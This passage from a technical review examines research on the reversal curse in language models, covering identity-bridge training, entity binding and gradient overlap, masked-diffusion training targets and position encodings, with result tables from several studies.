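With these sentences, accuracy on the reverse question rose to nearly 50% for both couples and parents, while training on forward facts alone left it at about zero. Ma and colleagues' abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference website gives 40% instead. They chose the best of six learning rates and three weight decay settings and do not describe a separate validation set, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

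The model still went through a copying phase. Within a few steps, it was answering nearly every reverse question by repeating the name in the question. The copying rate fell to about 10% in the first 200 steps and then slowly rose again. Ma and colleagues identify this shortcut as the method's main limitation.

The rephrasing turns reversal into the city-and-language task. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" correspond to two people in the same group, because both have the name Bob. The training data give the wife of "Alice's husband", and the model is tested on naming Bob's wife. Ma and colleagues proved that their one-layer versions of the two problems are equivalent if the identity relation's vector lies halfway between the forward and reverse vectors.

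The rephrased data also help in practice because they contain the word "wife" in a question whose answer is a wife, so the model can learn what kind of answer goes with the word. The minus sign is no longer needed, but the theory has to assume instead that the model handles "Alice's husband" as a single input, much as it handles a name.

### Whether the added sentence teaches the reverse fact

Ma and colleagues say that their method works without training on reversed data. One objection is that "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" already trains the model to give Alice as an answer to "wife". If the model internally computes that Alice's husband is Bob, training on this sentence amounts to training on "The wife of Bob is Alice".

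But the sentence does not contain the answer to the test question, because it never mentions Bob and is true whoever Alice's husband is. A model could learn all 100 such sentences by copying the first name in the question, but it would then answer the reverse questions wrongly. A model that had learned only that the answer is one of the 100 wives would be right about 1% of the time. To reach 50%, the model must have combined the sentence with the forward fact, the only place where the couple appear together.

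But the method does train much of what the reverse query requires. Every wife in the test is a target after the word "wife" in training, so none of them is a never-target token. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that reversal requires training in which the source is a prediction target. Being a target is not sufficient, however, because the plain version failed even though "The name of Alice is Alice" also makes Alice a target.

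The result therefore shows that a model can assemble a reverse fact from two pieces, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a general rule of inversion. A test for such a rule could give the model the rephrased sentence for half of the couples and only the plain identity sentences for the other half, then ask the reverse question about the second half. Ma and colleagues do not report such a test. Evidence from two-hop reasoning suggests that the effect would be limited to the entities that had the right examples. When Lin and colleagues removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion left intact.

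The theory also suggests that the method could reverse too much, since the nuclear norm does not depend on whether a relation has a valid inverse. Huang and colleagues found that models readily extend accidental associations. The theorems and experiments on the identity bridge for reversal cover only one-to-one pairs, with a single relation and its inverse. In Lin and colleagues' two-hop task, accuracy fell in every architecture they tried as the number of first-step relations increased from one to nine.

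### Repetition, weight decay and name length

With a single copy of the forward sentence, the model could reverse some facts, but using six copies helped considerably. Ma and colleagues conclude that the forward facts should supply most of the gradient, with the identity sentences only constraining the solution.

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) gives a possible reason. It analyses a similar inference in a simplified transformer, where two entities share one property and the model must transfer a second property from one to the other. Its theorem covers a finite number of training steps, whereas the nuclear-norm results describe only the limit. The theorem requires examples of the shared property to be more frequent than examples of the second, by a factor that grows with the fifth root of the number of entity pairs. In the couples data, the shared property is the name Bob,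 and the repeated sentence is one of the two that establish it. However, the requirement may come from the method of proof, because the paper's trained models also succeeded when both kinds of example were equally frequent.

They also proved that the transfer depends on the order of training. It works if the model first learns that the two entities are alike and then learns the second property. It fails if one of the examples that show the likeness comes last. For the couples, it would fail if the model learned "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" before the forward fact.

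This could help explain why pretrained models show the reversal curse at all. Lin and colleagues point out that such models can already copy and restate names, which is a kind of identity bridge, but are trained on a new forward fact only during fine-tuning. The proof is weak support for this idea, because Xu and colleagues trained only the final layer in the second phase, so the earlier representations could not change.

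Weight decay tests the nuclear-norm account more directly, because shrinking the factors of a product favours a small nuclear norm. In the couples task, reverse accuracy was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, between 42% and 55% for settings from 0.20 to 0.40, and 33% at 0.45. The rise fits the theory, but the theory does not predict the later fall. The theory also suggests why a weight decay of 0.9 failed to help the deep transformers of Zhu and colleagues. Their data had no identity examples, and with forward facts alone, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has a reverse weight of zero.

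Name length had the largest effect. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each "name" was a number that the model reads as one token, such as "34". It was about 10% for three-token names, such as "Catalina", and the results near 50% came from two-token names. Numbers differ from names in more than length, so length may not explain the whole difference. But the theory gives each entity one input vector and one output vector, and a real model comes closest to that when each name is one token. With a longer name, the model has to combine several tokens to recognise the entity in the question and produce several in the right order to name it in the answer. The theorems do not cover either step.

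## Whether the failure is one of binding entity representations

In cognitive science, the binding problem is how a mind connects separately processed pieces of information about one thing, such as an object's colour and shape. Wang and Sun conjecture that the reversal curse is a case of this problem. Reading "Daphne Barrington directed" and writing "Daphne Barrington" involve the same person, but a model may use unrelated representations of her for the two tasks.

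One proposal is that binding fails in two ways. The first is inconsistency, in which the model represents an entity one way when reading about it as a subject and another, unconnected way when predicting it as an object. What the model learns about the entity in one role is then missing in the other. The second is entanglement, in which different entities share too much of their representations, so an update meant for one also changes the others' representations.

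### Why names of several tokens are a special problem

The inconsistency is easiest to see with names longer than one token. Suppose the director Daphne Barrington's name is two tokens, "Daphne" and "Barrington". When the model reads the name, no single input vector represents the director, so the network has to combine the two tokens into an internal vector somewhere in its middle layers. When the model writes the name, it first scores "Daphne" against every other token, using an output vector shared by every Daphne in the data, and then scores "Barrington".

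So the model represents the director as one entity when she is the subject, but when she is the object it only predicts the two parts of her name in turn. Tied embeddings don't fix this, because the shared vector for "Daphne" represents the first name, not the person.

The failure can disappear when each entity has a single learnable embedding. If the model also uses that embedding to score the entity as an answer, a change made in one role also applies in the other.

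### How an update spreads to the wrong entity

Wang and Sun express entanglement as a formula in which the unwanted part of an update grows with the overlap α·β, where α lists how strongly each hidden unit in the network responds to one entity's name and β lists the same for another entity. A weight matrix W turns these responses into the entities' representations, Wα and Wβ. The formula follows from the chain rule for a single layer of weights.

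Now train on a fact about the first entity. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its representation, then the gradient with respect to W is the outer product gαᵀ, and the step is

W ← W − η g αᵀ

Multiplying the new W by α and by β gives

change in the first entity's representation = −η (α·α) g

change in the second entity's representation = −η (α·β) g

Both representations move in the same direction, and the second moves α·β / α·α times as far as the first. The loss on this fact does not involve the second entity, so nothing in the gradient step limits this side effect on its representation.

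If three hidden units respond to the tokens Daphne, Barrington and Miller respectively, then a director called Daphne Barrington is represented by α = (1, 1, 0) and one called Daphne Miller by β = (1, 0, 1). Since α·α = 2 and α·β = 1, whatever the model learns about Barrington it also learns about Miller, half as strongly. The relative overlap shrinks if the network also has units that respond only to a whole name.

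| What the hidden units respond to | α·α | α·β | Unwanted change as a share of the wanted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single name tokens | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Single tokens, and whole names twice as strongly | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Single tokens, and whole names four times as strongly | 18 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Whole names only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the same as giving each entity an embedding of its own.

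Small unintended changes to other entities can add up. Suppose entities have two-token names, each token appears in ten names, and no two entities share both tokens. Every entity then shares a token with 18 others. If units respond only to single tokens, a gradient step on one fact changes each of those 18 half as much as the intended entity, so the unintended changes total nine times the intended one.

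Entangled models still learn their forward facts well, probably because training corrects the leaks wherever they raise the training loss. Suppose the model needs to move Barrington's representation by +1 along some direction and Miller's by −1. If half of each update leaks into the other, a step of that size on each moves Barrington by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and Miller by −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Both move in the right direction at half the speed, so more steps can complete the change. But when a reverse query is missing from the training data, no later step corrects any errors that leaks from other facts have caused in its answer.

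### Reversal with one embedding per entity

To isolate binding, Wang and Sun first replaced names with one learnable embedding per entity. The data had six relations, each paired with its inverse. They split the entities 5 to 3 between facts trained in both directions and facts trained in only one. For each one-way fact, they trained on a randomly chosen direction and tested the other.

Ordinary transformers learned to reverse these facts. With between 1 and 18 layers, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on the missing direction ranged from 0.81 to 0.975, over three random seeds for each depth. A query scores at most ½ when the correct entity isn't ranked first, so an MRR of 0.81 means that the correct entity came first on at least 62% of the queries, and 0.975 means at least 95%. Ranking 1,000 candidates at random would give an MRR of about 0.007.

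Wang and Sun trained for 3 million steps and reported results from the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that scored highest. Choosing a checkpoint this way can inflate the score, but it can't raise it from chance level to 0.81.

When they gave the entities two-token names instead, accuracy on the reverse queries was 0.0%, whether or not the token embeddings were tied. Accuracy is stricter than MRR, since the model has to produce both tokens and gets no credit for a near miss, but that doesn't explain the gap, because even the weakest single-embedding model ranked the right entity first most of the time.

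The exchange argument, which concerns output vectors that training never singles out, also does not easily explain the failure with two-token names. When several entities share each name token, the tokens of a missing answer are usually targets in other facts, so the model has been trained to produce each half of the name. It seems to lack a connection between the input name and the output name.

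The success of the one-layer model does not contradict the one-layer theorem, because the theorem leaves out two parts of an ordinary one-layer transformer, the trainable embeddings that many facts share and the feed-forward block after the attention.

### Why other single-token models failed

Zhu and colleagues also used one token per entity, and their transformers never got above chance on the missing direction, although 140 of the 200 pairs appeared in both directions. If single-token entities were enough for binding, and binding were enough for reversal, those models should have succeeded, though the two experiments differ in several respects.

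| | Zhu and colleagues, main experiment | Wang and Sun, one embedding per entity |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of inverse relations | 1 | 6 |
| Layers | 24 | 1 to 18 |
| Training steps | about 18,000 | 3 million |
| Batch size | 64 | 512 or 1,024 |
| AdamW learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Weight decay | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Same vector as input and output | probably | unstated |
| Reverse queries | chance | MRR 0.81 to 0.975 |

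Depth is unlikely to be the cause, because success at 18 layers and failure at 12, a depth Zhu and colleagues also tried, rule out a simple depth limit. A lack of weight decay is also unlikely to be the cause, because the failed models had more weight decay.

#### Data size and training time

Many two-way examples are not enough by themselves to make a model learn the rule, even though a larger dataset makes it harder to memorise both directions instead. Zhu and colleagues' training also failed with 350 two-way pairs, and Coda-Forno and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. Their 1,000-entity dataset held out only 200 of its 40,000 sequences, so the model saw 19,800 facts both ways, but next-token prediction still failed on the held-out sequences.

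Training time is harder to dismiss. At 3 million steps with batches of at least 512, the successful models processed around 1.5 billion examples. The failed ones processed about 1 million, or 3,000 passes through 340 sentences. Small transformers sometimes generalise only long after they have fitted their training data, which is known as grokking. Running the 200-pair experiment for 3 million steps would take little compute and would test whether training stopped too early.

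#### Entities that are targets in other facts

With one relation pair and one fact per entity, the answer to every test question is a token that was never a target in training. With six relation pairs, this is unlikely if each entity takes part in at least one fact for every pair. The source entity of a test fact then has at least five other facts in which it could be a target. Even if all of these are one-way, each gives it a 50% chance of being the target, so the probability that it is never a target is at most (½)⁵, or about 3%.

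Wang and Sun do not state this; it is an inference from the published design. If it is right, nearly all their test answers had appeared during training as answers to something, while none of the test answers in the 200-pair experiment had.

However, being a target in other sequences is not sufficient for an entity to be retrieved in reverse. Each entity in the 1,000-entity dataset is the target of 40 sequences on average, and reversal still failed. The training documents for that dataset also contained up to five random tokens before and after each fact, unlike those in the successful experiment, but nobody has shown that this explains the different results.

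#### Whether input and output share a vector

If input and output vectors are separate, being a target elsewhere may not help at all. The exchange argument extends to this case, although the extension is unpublished. Suppose all of Daphne's and Miles's facts are one-way, and the two are sources in the same relations and targets in the same relations. We can then swap their names in the training data wherever they are targets and leave them alone wherever they are sources.

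The random design was equally likely to produce the swapped dataset. A model with separate vectors will learn the same things from it, on average over random starting points, except that the two output vectors are swapped. If Daphne outscored Miles on "Journey directed-by" before the swap, Miles outscores Daphne after it. But the sentence "Daphne directed Journey" is in both datasets, so Daphne is the right answer both times, and she has only a 50% chance of outscoring Miles. Nothing in the data shows that the Daphne who directs films and the Daphne who appears as an answer are the same person.

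Six relation pairs allow 64 combinations of source and target roles. Among 1,000 entities with only one-way facts, about 16 would share each combination, and the model could do no better than guess among them. That would limit the MRR to about 0.2.

Scores of 0.81 and above therefore suggest that the models used the same vector for an entity in both roles, that the tested entities also had some two-way facts, or that there were too few one-way entities for the limit to affect the scores. The first seems the most natural reading, since Wang and Sun describe the loss as running over the embeddings of all concepts, but their appendix does not settle the question.

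A shared vector can't be the whole explanation either, because the models in the 200-pair experiment probably had one. Most plausibly, reversal in these models requires a vector that serves both roles, training data in which nearly every entity appears in both roles, and long training on many two-way facts. The near-zero score on the 1,000-entity dataset is still hard to reconcile with this explanation. Rerunning the successful experiment with a single relation pair, and then with separate vectors for the two roles, would show which of these conditions matter.

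### Predicting an entity instead of its tokens

If two-token names fail because the model predicts tokens, then predicting whole entities should help. Wang and Sun tested this with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts a representation of the missing item rather than the item itself. The network turns the source's name into one vector. From this vector and the relation, it computes a prediction h. It also turns the target's name into a vector, and training makes h match that vector better than it matches the vectors of other entities. A loss of this kind is called contrastive, and its standard form is

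loss = −log [ exp(h·c(target)) / sum of exp(h·c(v)) over the entities v being compared ]

where c(v) is the vector the network computes from the name of v. This is the familiar softmax and cross-entropy, with computed entity vectors in place of a fixed table of token vectors. The name "Daphne Barrington" now leads to a vector of her own in both roles.

With this change, models reversed held-out facts about entities with multi-token names without the two usual workarounds, which are training on reversed copies of those facts and letting the network read text in both directions. This is good evidence that inconsistency is a cause, because the facts still train only one direction and the loss keeps its mathematical form. But the change also removes a difficulty that has little to do with binding, since the model no longer has to generate the answer token by token.

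#### Name overlap, width and depth

Entanglement remains possible in the contrastive model because the network still computes each entity's vector from shared name tokens. According to the overlap formula, the more entities share a name token, the larger the leaks should be and the worse the model should reverse. A wider network should do better, because vectors with more entries overlap less by chance. Wang and Sun varied the number of entities per name token and increased the width from 768 to 1,280. For random vectors, the increase in width would cut the typical overlap by a little over a fifth, from about 0.036 to 0.028.

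They take the results as support for entanglement, but neither manipulation isolates its effect. Names that share more are harder to tell apart with or without entanglement, and a wider network has more parameters for everything it does.

They also varied depth, for which the formula gives no clear prediction. With more layers, the model can form units that respond to whole names, which would reduce the overlap, but each added layer also adds weights that all the entities share.

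#### Memory layers

A memory layer reduces overlap more directly. It is a large table of trainable vectors from which each input retrieves only a few. If each name selects 4 of 1,000 entries at random, two names share no entries about 98% of the time. So α·β is exactly zero for nearly every pair of entities, and a gradient step on one doesn't change the other's entries.

Adding memory layers to the contrastive model improved reversal further. The two models had 61.1 and 61.4 million parameters, so the gain did not come from size. This comparison is therefore the clearest evidence that entanglement matters.

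With memory layers, a model that predicted tokens in the usual way still failed, just as the plain transformer had. This fits the distinction between the two failures, because storing each entity separately does not connect the entity a model reads with the one it writes. Reducing entanglement seems to help only once the two roles are connected.

#### What the design supplies by hand

The contrastive model is helped considerably by its training data, which are already divided into a subject, a relation and an object, and by its design, which makes each name one vector. A model trained on ordinary text would have to learn which words refer to an entity, and that "Daphne Barrington", "Barrington" and "the director" may all refer to the same one. It would also need some way of turning the chosen vector back into a name.

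The experiments therefore show that transformers can learn reversal when the experimenters have already solved much of the binding problem for them. How a language model could learn to solve it from raw text is still an open question.

### Multi-token names that did not prevent reversal

Predicting names token by token sometimes works. In Kim and colleagues' family data, the invented relatives have first, middle and last names, as in "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". Some of the 12-layer models trained on this data with an ordinary next-token loss inferred the withheld parents almost perfectly.

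By the overlap formula, this dataset should be hard. All ten members of a family share two of their three names, so with units that respond to single tokens, two thirds of any update to one relative would leak to each of the others. But the shared names also make the task easier. The model can copy "Scott Wall" from the question, so it only needs to recall a first name, which is close to the single-token case. It still has to use a son or daughter fact in reverse to get from a child to a parent, although the husband and wife facts show which parent is the father.

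The editing experiments on these models test more closely how updates spread. Kim and colleagues made 50 edits per model, each replacing a husband with a man of the same family name, and trained only the output matrix of one feed-forward block. This almost exactly matches the setting of the overlap formula, with W as the output matrix and α as the block's hidden activations, except that they used Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

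In the models that could reverse, edits carried over to related facts and disturbed unrelated ones less than in the other models. The successful models seem to have high overlap between facts that imply one another, which would explain the carry-over, and low overlap between the rest, which would explain the smaller disturbance. Measuring α·β inside these models would test this.

### How binding relates to the gradient account

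The overlap formula also relates the two binding failures. Let α now be the hidden activations for Daphne as a subject, and β those for Daphne as an object. An update in one role carries over to the other in the proportion α·β / α·α. Inconsistency occurs when this overlap is too small, or when the two roles use different weights and there is no overlap. Entanglement occurs when the activations for two different people overlap too much.

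The same kind of factor appears in the bilinear model, where a forward step changes the reverse logit in proportion to x·y, the overlap between the embeddings of Daphne and Journey. The binding and gradient accounts are therefore compatible, since the gradient account describes the update that a forward example produces and binding determines which other representations that update affects.

Binding is therefore a condition for a certain kind of reversal, but it doesn't fully explain the reversal curse. Tied single-token embeddings bind an entity's two roles perfectly, yet a forward step can still lower the reverse logit or leave it unchanged. For this kind of reversal, the update has to reach the right entity, and the weights for "directed by" also have to act like the transpose of those for "directed". In the 200-pair experiment, the model may have bound entities perfectly but failed because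 its weights lacked this transpose relation.

Binding can also come from training instead of the architecture. In the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues, each entity starts with unconnected input and output vectors, a pure case of inconsistency, and training on the identity bridge connects them. In their language-model experiments, accuracy fell as names got longer, which fits the idea that this link is harder to form when a name has several tokens.

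Coda-Forno and colleagues appear to offer evidence against binding. They studied models that reverse successfully because they were trained to fill in hidden words, including the source. If these models had formed one concept of each fact, the internal states for "Daphne directed" and "Journey directed-by" should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. They compared activations in the feed-forward blocks just before the model answers, averaged over 20 facts, and found that the forward and reverse states stayed far apart at every depth.

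They also tested whether the state for a fact differs from the state for its reverse in a consistent way, even if the two states are far apart. For each fact, they subtracted the reverse state from the forward state, then trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from differences between two separate facts. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In a model that reads in both directions, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source. They conclude that both models store a fact and its reverse as two entries, but note that a linear test can't rule out a more complicated connection.

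This shows that a model can answer reverse queries without a single, direction-free record of each fact. It is weaker evidence about whether the model binds entities. The states are taken just before the answer, when one has to produce Journey and the other Daphne, so they would differ even in a model that used the same vector for Daphne throughout. A test of binding would compare the representation of Daphne that the model forms when it reads her name with the one it forms when it is about to write her name, then change one and check whether the other changes with it.

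## What changing the prediction target shows about the cross-entropy loss

Researchers often attribute the reversal curse to the training objective, as *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) did in part soon after the failure became known. A training objective combines a loss function with a choice of targets. The loss function, here cross-entropy, turns the probability of the correct token into a penalty. The choice of targets determines which tokens the model has to predict and what context it can use to predict them. The one-layer theorem of Zhu and colleagues suggests that the targets matter more than the loss function, because its result for the reverse direction holds for any loss computed from the forward query. Experiments can test this by keeping cross-entropy and changing the targets.

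### Training the inverse directly

The simplest change is to make B the input and A the target. Sahasrabudhe did this with random strings, training a separate model for each direction. GPT-2's losses were the same both ways when the pairs were one-to-one. When five A strings shared each B, the loss from B to A ended 1.16 nats further above its theoretical minimum than the loss from A to B. For an MLP, a feed-forward network without attention, the difference was only 0.22 nats. Sahasrabudhe concludes that left-to-right transformers have extra difficulty learning inverse mappings.

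The design doesn't support that conclusion. Both strings are random, and both models read their input first and write their answer second, so neither direction is backward. With one-to-one pairs, the two tasks are statistically identical, so the losses had to agree. With five A strings per B string, A to B is many-to-one and B to A is one-to-many. If there are 40,000 pairs, the A-to-B model has 8,000 different answers to learn, each appearing five times per pass through the data, while the B-to-A model has 40,000, each appearing once. This difference alone could produce a gap, and the MLP's smaller gap may only mean that it memorised strings more easily.

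The losses are also hard to interpret because the chance level depends on how many tokens a string has. A model that has learned nothing about the pairs has a total loss of 8 × log 36, or about 28.7 nats, on eight characters from an alphabet of 36. The standard GPT-2 loss averages over tokens, so chance is 3.58 nats with eight tokens and 4.78 with six. The one-to-one loss of 3.60 could therefore reflect partial learning or pure guessing, depending on the token count.

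The theoretical minimum has a similar problem. When five sources fit equally well, the lowest possible loss for the whole string is log 5, or 1.61 nats. If the string has six tokens, that is only 0.27 nats per token. Sahasrabudhe subtracted the full 1.61. If the loss was per token, the gap with six tokens would be about 2.5 nats instead of 1.16.

Two experiments that used ordinary cross-entropy give better evidence that this loss can teach the reverse direction. Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer that learned 140 pairs almost perfectly in both directions, and Kitouni and colleagues solved their backward task by adding copies with the two entities swapped. In both experiments, the source was one of the tokens the model was trained to predict.

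### Hiding words at random

Kitouni and colleagues also changed which tokens the model had to predict, keeping the text in its original order instead of adding swapped copies. They hid some tokens and trained the model to fill them in from the rest, again with cross-entropy. One version hid the same proportion of tokens in every text, and another drew a new proportion for each text, from none to all. The next table gives the percentage of exact answers on their task with made-up keys and values.

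| Training | Key to value | Value to key |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 100 | 0 |
| Fill in blanks, fixed proportion | 21 | 22 |
| Fill in blanks, random proportion | 100 | 100 |

Hiding a fixed proportion of the tokens removed the difference between the directions, but the model did badly in both. Kitouni and colleagues explain that an entity may be longer than the hidden part, so some of its tokens stay visible and the model rarely has to produce the whole entity from its partner. Hiding a random proportion sometimes leaves only the partner visible, so the model has to produce the whole entity.

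The main comparison used a different architecture for each kind of training, which could have affected the results. But Kitouni and colleagues found consistent results when they repeated the experiments with one architecture throughout, so the choice of targets is the more likely cause.

The model trained with random hiding still learned the order of the entities. In another test, each text linked three entities in a chain, A to B to C, and the model had to name C when asked what follows B and A when asked what precedes B. The model trained with random hiding answered both questions perfectly. A left-to-right model trained on swapped copies that weren't marked as swapped was right only about half the time, and it gave the entity from the wrong side in 44% of cases.

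Random hiding helps less on more realistic data. On 10,000 invented biographies, a model trained on next-token prediction never recovered a person's full name from the date of birth, while one trained with random hiding did so 68% of the time. That backward score was still rising long after the forward score had reached 100%. On questions about Wikipedia articles, a small model scored 11% forward and 7.9% backward with random hiding, compared with 14% forward and 4.3% backward with next-token training.

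### From a blank on the left to a blank on the right

Masked diffusion models use the same kind of training at a larger scale, and they generate text by starting from blanks and filling them in over several steps. From "Daphne directed Journey", such a model gets the training example "(blank) directed Journey", where it has to predict the source, Daphne, with Journey visible.

Jeon and colleagues point out that this does not yet explain success on the reverse query, "Journey directed-by (blank)". Both questions ask for Daphne given Journey, but the reverse query puts the blank after Journey instead of before it. The model has to apply something it learned from the first arrangement to the second. Their paper calls the first question "forward", but "trained-order query" is a clearer name because the question already asks for the source.

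Their one-layer model splits each logit into stored evidence and attention. The contribution of Journey to Daphne's logit is

α · w(Journey → Daphne)

where α is the attention weight that the blank gives to Journey, and w is the effective weight, which Jeon and colleagues write as an entry of a matrix Y. Position affects only α. This is true of RoPE and ALiBi, two common ways of telling a transformer how far apart tokens are. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi adds a number that depends on distance to the attention score. Neither changes the value vectors, so Journey supplies the same evidence on either side of the blank.

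Proposition 4.1 shows what a training step on the trained-order query does to this evidence. If Journey appears once, a gradient step of size η changes the weights by

change in w(Journey → Daphne) = η α (1 − p(Daphne))

change in w(Journey → v) = −η α p(v), for every other token v

In the four-token vocabulary from the start, all weights begin at zero and the three positions get equal attention. With η = 1, one step with the changed target raises the weight from Journey to Daphne by 0.25 and lowers the other three weights from Journey by 0.083 each. A left-to-right step on the same sentence leaves all four at zero, because Journey comes last and is never an input. On the reverse query with equal attention, the updated weights from Journey alone raise the probability of Daphne from 0.25 to about 0.27.

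Theorem 4.5 states the same result as gradient alignment, restricted to the weights that start from Journey. Let α and p belong to the trained-order query and α′ and p′ to the reverse query. The inner product of the two gradients is

α α′ [ (1 − p(Daphne)) (1 − p′(Daphne)) + sum of p(v) p′(v) over the other tokens v ]

Every term is positive, so a small enough step on these weights must lower the reverse loss. In the example the inner product is 0.083, whereas in the left-to-right model with one-hot tokens it is zero. Both models use the same loss function, but only the masked model has to predict the source from the target, which trains the weight that the reverse query depends on.

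#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem, like the one-layer theorem of Zhu and colleagues, treats the effective weights as separate parameters. It does not cover the query and key matrices. When Jeon and colleagues analysed the original matrices in a reduced model, only the output matrix's contribution to the alignment was certain to be positive, and the other contributions could have either sign. In trained models, however, the total alignment over all parameters was positive.

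A lower reverse loss also doesn't guarantee the right answer. The reverse query succeeds only if the blank attends to Journey strongly enough and the other tokens in the sentence don't favour a wrong name. Jeon and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model where Journey is the only informative token, the reverse probability tends to 1 with ALiBi, and also with RoPE if the blank's query vector meets a certain condition.

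For ordinary sentences, they prove the weaker result that attention scores in the two arrangements are correlated. With ALiBi the correlation is exactly 1, because the scores differ only by a constant. With RoPE it is at least 0.337 on average for distances up to 50 tokens and the vector sizes they checked. The RoPE result assumes that, in each two-dimensional plane RoPE rotates, key vectors vary at least as much along the direction of the query as across it. In their trained models, this was true of only 55% to 57% of the planes.

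### The one-layer test

To test the theory, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on strings made up of a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner and zeros as padding. The lowercase letter always came before the uppercase one. The three-character training strings for one pair were dD0, d0D and 0dD. The masked model then had to recover the lowercase letter from the uppercase one, with the two letters in the trained order and in the swapped order.

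| String length | Masked model, trained order | Masked model, swapped order | Left-to-right model, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 43.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 97.4% | 55.7% | 0% |
| 30 | 96.9% | 33.9% | 0% |
| 40 | 97.3% | 38.4% | 0% |

If all 26 letters were in use, random guessing would score about 4%, so the masked model clearly transferred part of what it had learned. The averages cover three training runs per length, except at length 20, where Jeon and colleagues left out one run that had failed to learn even the trained order.

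The left-to-right model learned its forward direction to at least 99.8% but failed on the reverse, even though the lowercase letter is sometimes a target. In a string such as 0dD, the model has to predict d after a zero. But the zero gives no information about which letter comes next, and the model never has to predict d with D in the context. So having the source as a target somewhere in the data is not enough for the model to learn the reverse.

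The baseline's score of zero probably overstates the contrast. In the training strings, only padding or the end of the string follows an uppercase letter. A left-to-right model therefore learns to output a zero after D, even if it has stored some information about D's partner.

#### Changing only the position encoding

The masked model had the right targets in every run and still failed on about half of the swapped strings or more. Jeon and colleagues then kept the loss, the targets and the data fixed and changed how the model encodes position. At length 10, the results were:

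| Position encoding | Trained order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The ranking was the same at length 20, with 27.8%, 55.7% and 99.5% on the swapped strings. So choosing the right target is not enough either. The architecture strongly affects whether a model can use what it learned from one arrangement in the other.

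The theory explains only some of this pattern. Learned absolute positions add a position vector to each token's embedding before the model computes the value vector. Jeon and colleagues argue that the evidence then depends on position and no longer fits into one shared entry. But in their one-layer formula, the position vector only adds a second term, which depends on the position and the candidate answer but not on the letter D, so the weight from D to d is still shared. The low score more likely comes from attention, which also depends on position, or from the feed-forward block, which the formula omits.

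Attention does not fully explain the RoPE result. In the swapped strings of length 10, the blank's median attention weight on the uppercase letter was 0.59, compared with 0.10 under uniform attention. This was the right letter to attend to, and it got the highest weight in every query checked, but the model still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. Evidence from the other tokens, or the parts of the network outside the formula, must have interfered.

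ALiBi got its near-perfect score on a task where swapping the order never changes the correct answer, so a model that ignored order would do equally well. Jeon and colleagues caution that the result is not a general ranking of position encodings, since many tasks depend on order.

### Large masked diffusion models

Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on facts stated in one direction. LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models, and the others generate text from left to right. The next table shows their accuracy on the reverse questions. T-REx is a collection of facts with several kinds of relation.

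| Model | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

These models differ in their pretraining data as well as their targets, and that data may already include facts about the parents and children, who are real people. But pretraining is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the probability LLaDA gave to the correct reverse answer rose steadily while it trained on forward facts. Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model, which may be why its results are less consistent.

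In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for LLaDA, and their training design helps explain why. They first trained the model for three passes over forward statements, with tokens hidden at random. They then trained it for 50 passes over questions and answers, hiding only the answer. During this much longer second stage, only one entity in each pair was ever the target.

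The clearest results come from pairing companies (A) with their chief executives (B). The first stage was the same each time, and only the question in the second stage changed.

| Question in the second stage | Test: name A's CEO | Test: say whose company A is | Test: name the company B heads | Test: name B's company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's CEO is whom? | 83.74% | 77.78% | 0.35% | 0.29% |
| A is whose company? | 80.26% | 81.79% | 0.18% | 0.24% |
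| B is CEO of what? | 0.24% | 0.12% | 88.04% | 83.97% |
| B's company is what? | 0.18% | 0.24% | 63.23% | 89.33% |

The model could name whichever entity was the answer in the second stage, but almost never the other. Reading in both directions did not help, and neither did the random hiding in the first stage, which had made both entities targets. The model may have forgotten the other direction, or it may have learned that answers are always executives, or always companies. Either would be an effect of the choice of targets, since the loss was cross-entropy throughout.

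The same paper's results on parents and children are harder to interpret, because unfamiliar wording lowered accuracy at least as much as reversal did. After training on "A's parent is whom?", the model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.00% of the time and "Who is B's child?" 46.73% of the time. But it scored only 24.45% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the same parent in different words.

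He et al. attribute part of the failure to hiding and predicting names in pieces. This resembles the binding explanation, but hiding whole names at once only raised the score on "Who is B's child?" from 46.73% to 48.84%.

### Predicting the source from the target

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested the prediction targets most directly. Besides the 1,000-entity dataset, they used comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), the fictional celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, and a hierarchy of 110 invented categories. The training data stated most facts in both directions, but the test facts only in the forward direction. Models trained to predict the next token scored close to 0% on the reverse questions in all four datasets.

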